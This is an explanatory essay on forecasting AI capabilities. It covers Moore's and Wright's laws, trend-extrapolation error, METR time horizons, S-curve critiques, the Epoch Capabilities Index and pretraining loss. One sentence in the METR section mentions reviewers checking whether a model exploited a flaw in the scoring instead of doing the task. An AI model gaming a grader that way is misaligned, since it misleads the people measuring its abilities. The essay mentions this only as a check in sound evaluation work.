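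Transistor density kept pace with Moore's law for longer. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates from the spacing of transistors and wires that density doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002, close to Moore's revised rate. Chip designers report that progress has slowed across the industry since about 2010. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Brooks considers the law over after "a solid fifty year run", yet in 2019 the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung still claimed to be keeping up with it. In 2022 the head of Nvidia called the law dead, and the head of Intel disagreed.

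The parts of the trend slowed at different times. Speed stalled first, while density kept growing. Efficiency kept doubling, but each doubling took longer than the last. Someone who followed only transistor counts could have missed the stall in speed, which was the change that mattered most to computer owners.

### Does another technology take over?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He thought the end of Moore's law wouldn't matter much, because he saw it as one S-curve in a series in which each method of computing improves until it nears its limit and then a new method takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth method, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

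Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The doubling time shortened from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001. His explanation is a feedback loop. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, and computers help people to add to *W*, so

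d*W*/d*t* = *aW*,

which gives exponential growth. If spending on computers, *N*, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *aNW*, and the growth rate itself rises.

The weak point is Kurzweil's assumption that *a* is constant, which means that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, however much people already know. The chip industry's workforce grew 18-fold and the computers it used for design improved enormously, but density doubled no faster than before. That fits much better with an *a* that falls as the easier ideas run out.

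Tuomi's criticism applies to any such law. Moore first counted components on the cheapest chip, then in 1975 switched to the most complex chip available. Later writers applied the name to a chip's processing power, then to computing power in general, and then to its price. They usually gave a doubling or halving time of 18 months, which Moore never proposed. Moore joked that his name had become attached to "everything that changes exponentially".

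The choice of data points made the record look smoother. Moore's 1975 chart has no points for 1965 to 1968, because no product of those years came close to what he thought possible. The omission suited his purpose of tracing the limit of the technology. But in 1977 Intel's other founder, Robert Noyce, reprinted the chart for a general audience as a record of circuit complexity, and Mollick thinks this version established the public's idea of an unbroken law. Charts of the AI frontier also leave out most of what companies release, but they keep the years in which nothing improved.

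When Tuomi plotted all of Intel's processors, he found doubling times of roughly 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 family and 54 months for the early Pentium families. He concludes that Moore's law was never valid, but his figures support the milder conclusion that the two-year rule described the three decades as a whole well, though it described many shorter periods badly. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, or one doubling every 24 or 25 months. The 18-month version of the law fails even over the long run, since it predicts about 1.5 billion transistors for 2000, about 35 times the actual number.

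In an essay published a year before Tuomi's article, Kurzweil had already answered the charge of shifting measures. He calls transistor counts too narrow and proposes tracking computing speed per dollar throughout, which also reflects improvements in chip design. This is a good answer because a relay machine and a Pentium can appear on the same chart. Selection is still a problem, since someone has to choose the 49 machines.

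Evidence since 2001 gives less support to the claim of acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%). At that rate it doubles every 21 months, slower than the yearly doubling in Kurzweil's essay. He predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. Google's TPU v6e, one of the best-value chips in Epoch AI's data, provides 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations a second per $1,000. Even if each bit-operation counts as a full calculation, which is generous, that is less than a fifth of the target. Closing a gap of that size would take about four years at 49% a year, so his forecast of cheap hardware was premature but not absurd.

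### Using Moore's law to forecast AI

Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip. A chip with twice as many transistors can do more arithmetic, but what a computer can do with it depends on the program. Kurzweil accepted this, and called enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability.

Still, the history of chips refutes the general argument that exponential growth must soon stop. The number of transistors on a chip grew more than ten-million-fold in under five decades, while experts repeatedly expected the methods of the day to fail. In the late 1970s, many thought that printing circuits with light would stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies paid for expensive alternatives they did not need. But Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so estimating how long a typical exponential trend lasts would require looking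 at many technologies, including forgotten ones. It would also require comparing rival rules such as Wright's law, which ties falling costs to cumulative production instead of time.

The closest AI equivalent of Moore's original claim about cost is the price of getting a fixed result. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, through better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. That is much faster than the tenfold fall in five years that Moore forecast. A lower price lets more people afford the same performance, but it doesn't mean the best models will do anything new. Gundlach and colleagues also stress that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run.

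The computation used for AI is still getting cheaper. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Ordinary progress in transistors explains only part of this gain, and Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also credits designs specialised for AI. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. That is faster than Koomey's recent average for computers generally.

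These gains are much too slow to account for the growth in compute used to train frontier language models. That compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Chips that improve by 49% a year per dollar provide about a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of about 3.4 a year has to come mainly from spending on more chips and longer training runs. Forecasts can help here, as the roadmaps once did, by persuading investors that the next model will be worth its price. If training budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at their present rate, training compute would double about every 21 months instead of every five.

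## Fitting a curve and projecting it forward

Extending a trend line takes a few lines of code, but the forecaster has to make several choices, and some can move the forecast by years. METR's forecast for month-long software tasks is a good example because the researchers explained each choice.

Kwa and colleagues began with nine models from 2023 and 2024, across which the time horizon doubled about every six months. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, so any forecast would have depended on which models they included. They therefore wrote 66 very short tasks, which let them measure models as far back as GPT-2. The longer record produced the seven-month doubling time.

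Kwa and colleagues took the logarithm of each time horizon and fitted a straight line by least squares, choosing the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. A straight line and a hyperbola fitted to the untransformed time horizons matched the data poorly. The researchers rejected curves with more parameters because, with only 11 frontier models, these would probably have fitted random variation in the data.

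Taking the logarithm of task length treats every tenfold increase as an equal step in difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length is close to a straight line, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

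The fitted line reaches month-long tasks in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Kwa and colleagues got that interval by refitting the line to thousands of randomly altered versions of their data. The interval shows how precisely the data determine the past trend, but it doesn't account for a future change in the trend. They attribute most of their uncertainty to such changes and to doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work.

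### Testing trend lines on older technologies

One way to find out how far outcomes stray from a projected trend is to make a forecast using only the data available in an earlier year, then compare it with what happened. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer.

They modelled the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

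*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

Here *μ* is the drift, or average change per year, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. In a random walk a shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest value. A forecast from a fitted line like METR's returns to the line after an unusually good year, because that year counts as a temporary departure.

The forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

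*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term comes from the *τ* future shocks, each with variance *K*². The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which has variance *K*²/*m*. Projecting the drift over *τ* years multiplies that variance by *τ*². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back.

Suppose a time horizon doubles every seven months, a drift of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Suppose also that *K* is 0.5, the record contains six yearly changes, and the forecast extends three years ahead. The central forecast is growth by a factor of *e*^(3 × 1.19), or about 35. The variance is 0.25 × (3 + 9/6) = 1.125, so the standard deviation is 1.06, or a factor of 2.9 in either direction. A one-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours, with a one-standard-deviation range from 12 to 102 hours. The ends of that range are about eleven months behind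 and ahead of the central forecast.

In more than 6,000 trial forecasts up to 20 years ahead, errors grew over time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that shocks come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. The range must also allow for error in *K*, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same few data points. Both corrections together widen the range in the example to roughly 6 to 190 hours, though they are only approximate for so short a record.

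The assumed *K* of 0.5 may be too low. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies a *K* of about 0.92 at a drift of 1.19. With that value, even the uncorrected formula gives a range of 5 to 250 hours. But this extends their line beyond its data, since the fastest technology in the set, DNA sequencing, had a drift of only 0.84 a year.

The study still supports extrapolation. Trends did break, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless, and forecasts based on longer records were more accurate. However, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting halfway through the record couldn't have known which to remove. Applying the study to time horizons also assumes that they behave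 like costs.

### Time or production?

A trend plotted against time does not account for how much people are investing or producing. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates cost to production. It holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so unit cost is proportional to *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is cumulative production and *w* is a constant.

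Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time. They tested both on 62 technologies by forecasting from earlier data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

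The two laws performed so similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. If cumulative production *x* grows exponentially at rate *g*, then *x* is proportional to *e*^(*gt*) and Wright's law makes cost proportional to *e*^(−*wgt*), which is Moore's law with a rate of *wg*. Suppose the cost of solar panels falls by 26% every three years, and cumulative production doubles in the same time. We could explain the 26% fall by the passage of three years, as in Moore's law, or by the doubling of production, as in Wright's law.

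The forecasts differ only when the growth of production changes. If production began to double every 18 months, Wright's law would predict a 26% fall in cost every 18 months, whereas Moore's law would predict that costs keep falling at the same pace as before. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law would be right. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, and the two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction by similar amounts.

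The AI record has the same limitation. According to Kwa and colleagues, the compute used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. The time-horizon chart covers no period in which compute stopped growing, so it can't show whether horizons would keep doubling if it did.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic,

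*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the date of the inflection point and *r* the early growth rate. Long before *t*₀, this is almost the same as the exponential *Le*^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). If the ceiling were twice as high and the inflection came one doubling time later, that early exponential would be exactly the same. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate quite well while leaving the ceiling almost completely open.

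An S-curve falls away slowly from the exponential it started on. It is only 10% below the exponential when it has reached 10% of its ceiling, and 50% below at the inflection point. The uncertainty in time-horizon estimates can be larger than either gap. A LessWrong discussion of *How to game the METR plot* quotes METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the lower end is 62% below the estimate.

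Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves for ability over time to the same METR results. They fitted about equally well but led to very different forecasts for when models would reach a 50% success rate:

| Curve for ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (horizon grows exponentially) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
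| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (growth speeds up) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Fitting a quadratic instead of a straight line moves the forecast date for the 125-year threshold by 31 months. The 95% interval around the straight-line forecast is 28 months wide in total, so an error range calculated for one curve can leave out the largest source of error. The power law could have bent either way, and in Moss's fit it bent upwards, which is some evidence against a gradual slowdown. But the levelling-off curve fitted about as well.

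Curves that bend upwards have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, another LessWrong post, reports that changing this setting from 0.92 to 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR (2026) notes that there is little data on how fast growth will accelerate.

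### The S-curve of February 2026

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They presented this as a correction to METR, which they said had placed the inflection far in the future. An early version of the appendix they cite makes the weaker claim that it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come.

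They also proposed a model with two parts, the ability of the base model and the ability added by training it to reason:

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for the two parts: S-curves, exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves made by joining pieces of polynomials. They then compared how closely each version, and two single curves, matched the measured horizons:

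| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two parts, S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, splines | 512 |
| Two parts, exponentials | 2,875 |

The S-curve's seemingly overwhelming advantage depends on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They compared horizons in units of time, apparently minutes, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Measuring in minutes gives the early models very little weight. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve that put it at 200 seconds would be wrong by a factor of 100 but by only 3.3 minutes. A 10% error for o3, with its horizon of 110 minutes, is 11 minutes, which counts more than ten times as much once the errors are squared. With logarithms, the GPT-2 error would count over 2,000 times as much as the o3 error.

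Fitting minutes gives the most weight to recent models, which a forecaster may have good reason to want, but it also gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors. Errors in time horizons tend to be proportional to the horizon, as the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests. Fitting minutes also puts METR's line at a disadvantage, because METR chose that line to minimize a different kind of error.

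The last row of the table shows that the ranking proves little. If *γ*₂ is close to zero, the two-part exponential model becomes a single exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons in the table. They acknowledge that the different fitting methods make these comparisons unfair.

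The single S-curve also implies a ceiling that could be tested against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimate for o3, released seven weeks before the inflection date, was about 110 minutes. If the curve was at roughly that height at the inflection, its ceiling is about 3 hours 40 minutes.

This S-curve was wrong within months. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was already above the curve's ceiling, at 4 hours 49 minutes, although the interval around that estimate extends well below the ceiling. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) shows the next model released after the analysis breaking away from the curve. Fox's explainer started from a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, more than three times the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, but reducing 12 hours to allow for a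 change of that size still leaves almost eight hours.

The two-part model has not been tested in the same way. It puts the inflection for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. The METR chart that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, before the two forecasts diverge, so it can't show which is right.

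### S-curves on top of one another

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about what happens when several S-curves multiply. They take *k* curves of the same shape, with inflection points *α* apart:

*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*x* − *α*) × *σ*(*x* − 2*α*) × … × *σ*(*x* − *kα*),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) and *α* is at least 2. Before the first inflection, every curve is still growing almost exponentially, so the product grows roughly like *e*^(*kx*). As each curve passes its inflection, it stops contributing to growth. The growth rate falls from *k* to *k* − 1, then to *k* − 2, until the last curve levels off.

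Suppose three techniques would each double the time horizon every 21 months on their own. While all three are improving, the horizon doubles every seven months. After the first levels off, a doubling takes about ten and a half months, and after the second does, it takes 21. On a logarithmic chart, the line gradually becomes less steep.

In METR's record, by contrast, doubling times are shorter for recent models than for the whole period. The theorem alone can't explain this, because all its techniques are present from the start, but the two-part model can, because it adds reasoning as a new technique in late 2024.

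If new techniques keep arriving, S-curves can add up to steady exponential growth. For example, if each technique eventually multiplies the time horizon by 16 (four doublings) and a new one arrives every 28 months, the horizon doubles every seven months on average. Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming.

The aircraft speed record shows how such a series can end. Alexander describes three or four generations of engines, the last of which reached about 3,500 km/h. After that, nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop something faster, so the record has stood.

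Although Ge and colleagues' single S-curve failed, their argument still holds that an exponential that fits well can't show whether another technique as important as reasoning is coming. They say this is a question for people who know the field rather than for curve-fitting. They also admit that they assumed the two parts of their model multiply without testing it, that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that continued exponential growth is plausible. The title of their paper's version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which is much firmer than those caveats allow.

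### How long should a trend last?

Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but argues that knowing this doesn't help much in predicting when. He gives examples of forecasters who expected trends to level off too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten out, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would. He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such predictions fail.

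Alexander recommends Lindy's law to anyone who doesn't know what drives a trend. It is the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. More precisely, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *t*/(*T* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. He dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, so *T* is seven and the chance of the trend ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

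The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. If we count from September 2024, when the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out, *T* is about two years and the same rule gives a chance of about one half.

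## What the capability measures measure

How fast AI seems to improve depends partly on how capability is measured. The debate about trends relies mostly on three measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and usually gives them the same instructions as the AI. Kwa and colleagues paid them extra for speed or success and counted an attempt as failed if it ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average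 would be two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's judgement, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

A model then attempts each task on its own, typically six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers also check whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results. It assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

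*p* = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

The number *β* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside *σ* is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

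The same curve gives the 80% time horizon. Since *σ*(*x*) is 0.8 when *x* is ln 4, the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*). A *β* of 0.6 roughly fits Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and makes the 80% horizon about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If a model with that *β* succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 70 minutes. The formula also implies that it would succeed on 20% of 120-hour tasks, although METR had no tasks that long when it measured Opus 4.6.

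The gap between the two horizons helps explain why early models could do well on tests and still disappoint users. Kwa and colleagues noted when they announced the seven-month doubling time in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do some tasks that take experts hours, but could reliably complete only tasks that take them up to a few minutes.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of about that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

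Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If attempts were independent, a second try would raise the chance of at least one success to 75%. But in 83% of the cases Nguyen and Fithian examined, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

The human times also come from people who are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who may need much longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software and related fields. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, gives figures for other kinds of work in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR. Horizons in mathematics are similar, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts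 Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Some work is worth handing over only if the AI almost never fails, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

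### Running out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. METR tried to delay this in January 2026 with version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set of tasks as nearly saturated.

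Capability estimates become less precise as a model nears the limit of what a test can measure, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at just under 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of about 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2023.

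In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR tested how much time horizon estimates depend on reasonable choices in the analysis. The estimates used only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the curve for a model as strong as Opus 4.6 depended heavily on assumptions.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
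| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Leading models fall by about 30%, but possibly by anything from 0 to 60% |

Surprisingly, giving a model extra successes on easy tasks shortens its 50% horizon. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that take people only a few minutes. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is shallower. It therefore falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

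The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.5 had failed one of them every time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Developers could have trained on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not. Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Errors in the task lengths tend to push the highest horizons up. Barry estimates that four out of five timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, so a model that completes them gets too much credit.

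These corrections overlap, so they can't simply be added, and Barry finds that reasonable choices generally give results within METR's wide intervals. Still, most of the corrections lower the estimate, which suggests 12 hours was too high. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

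### Why the doubling time is more reliable

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. If the true horizon is *c* times the measured one, its logarithm differs by log *c* at every date, so the trend line on a log scale moves up or down but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Accounting for failed human attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

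An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. The measured horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours and GPT-4's estimate was right, there was one doubling fewer, and each took about 5.4 months. Such an error is plausible because METR has mostly guessed the lengths of its longest tasks. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that it could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the similar possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test it without more data.

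### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection, along with more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

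*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which lies between the doubling times METR calculated in January: 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR's original figure was seven months, though some press accounts of the update give it as four.

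The new level roughly matches the faster trend. A horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 40 hours in August. But the old and new levels were measured on different sets of tasks, and the 12-hour figure was probably too high. If the true figure was seven hours, the horizon would have had to double about every two and a half months to reach 40 hours by August.

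Each new collection of tasks costs more than the last, because harder tasks take experts longer to write and attempt. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, shocked many academics in 2024 by costing about $100,000. It argues that tests hard enough for later models will keep getting more expensive. If so, measurements will tend to be least precise for the newest models, which influence a forecast most.

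### How the ECI joins many tests together

An ordinary benchmark distinguishes between models only while they get some questions right and others wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* observes that models now pass through this range so quickly that no single test can show a long-run trend. In a collection of 37 tests that models take without first writing out their reasoning, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 tests, whereas GPT-5.5 had reached that level on only four, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*.

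The ECI deals with saturation by using item response theory, a set of methods that examiners use to compare people who have taken different tests. In a common version, each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

*σ*(*a*(*C* − *D*)).

To calculate the ECI, a computer finds the abilities, difficulties and values of *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. METR's formula has the same form, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while the ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how well models do on it.

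Suppose *a* is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one. On the easy test, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the hard test, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%, which puts C two units above B. B's results link the two tests, so C is four units above A even if A never took the hard test and C never took the easy one.

The formula also shows why saturation hides progress. A gain of one unit raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 99% to only 99.6%. On a 200-question test, the second increase is about one extra correct answer, which could easily be luck.

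The zero point and unit size of this scale are conventions. Predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every ability and difficulty, which leaves *C* − *D* unchanged, or if we multiply them all by 25 and divide every *a* by 25. Epoch AI therefore has to choose reference values for the scale, just as the Celsius scale uses water's freezing and boiling points. It sets GPT-5 at exactly 150, so GPT-5 has no error range in Epoch's table. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" found the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year. The recent rate on the ECI is about 14 points a year, a larger number mainly because ECI units are smaller.

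The ECI can draw on far more tests than METR can because nobody has to time people on every question, but a score of 160 has meaning only in comparison with other scores. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on all the tests. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer gets a score somewhere in between, and where it falls depends partly on which tests Epoch includes.

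### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures a model before it has learned to follow instructions or to reason step by step. The model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the one that actually came at position *i*, the loss is

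*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A loss of zero would require perfect prediction, which no model can achieve on ordinary text because the writer could often have chosen a different word.

Loss has two advantages over a benchmark. Every token provides some information, so a long text can show tiny differences between models, and no one has to write questions or time experts. But researchers can compare losses only on the same text, and they have to adjust for differences in how models divide it into tokens. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from later training, which includes most of what makes a reasoning model good at mathematics and programming. And a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 doesn't show which tasks the model can now do.

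Loss also has no obvious scale for measuring progress. Suppose it falls by the same amount two years in a row, from 2.0 to 1.9 and then to 1.8. If 1.6 is the lowest loss any model could reach on this text, the avoidable part falls by 25% in the first year, from 0.4 to 0.3, and by 33% in the second, to 0.2, so progress has sped up in percentage terms. Nobody knows the true limit for ordinary text, and estimates of it depend on the curve researchers fit.

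### Steady in one unit, accelerating in another

The same ambiguity affects every measure of ability. Suppose a chess program plays the same unchanging opponent every year, in games that can't end in a draw. The table shows its results in three units: its chance of winning, its odds of winning, and the natural logarithm of those odds.

| Year | Chance of winning | Log-odds | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
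| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 3 | 20.1 to 1 |

The program's chance of winning rises by 23, 15 and then 7 percentage points, so its progress is slowing by that measure. Its log-odds of winning, the logistic scale behind the ECI, rise by exactly one unit a year. Its odds of winning rise by a larger amount each year, so its progress is accelerating by that measure. All three columns describe the same games and rank the four versions in the same order.

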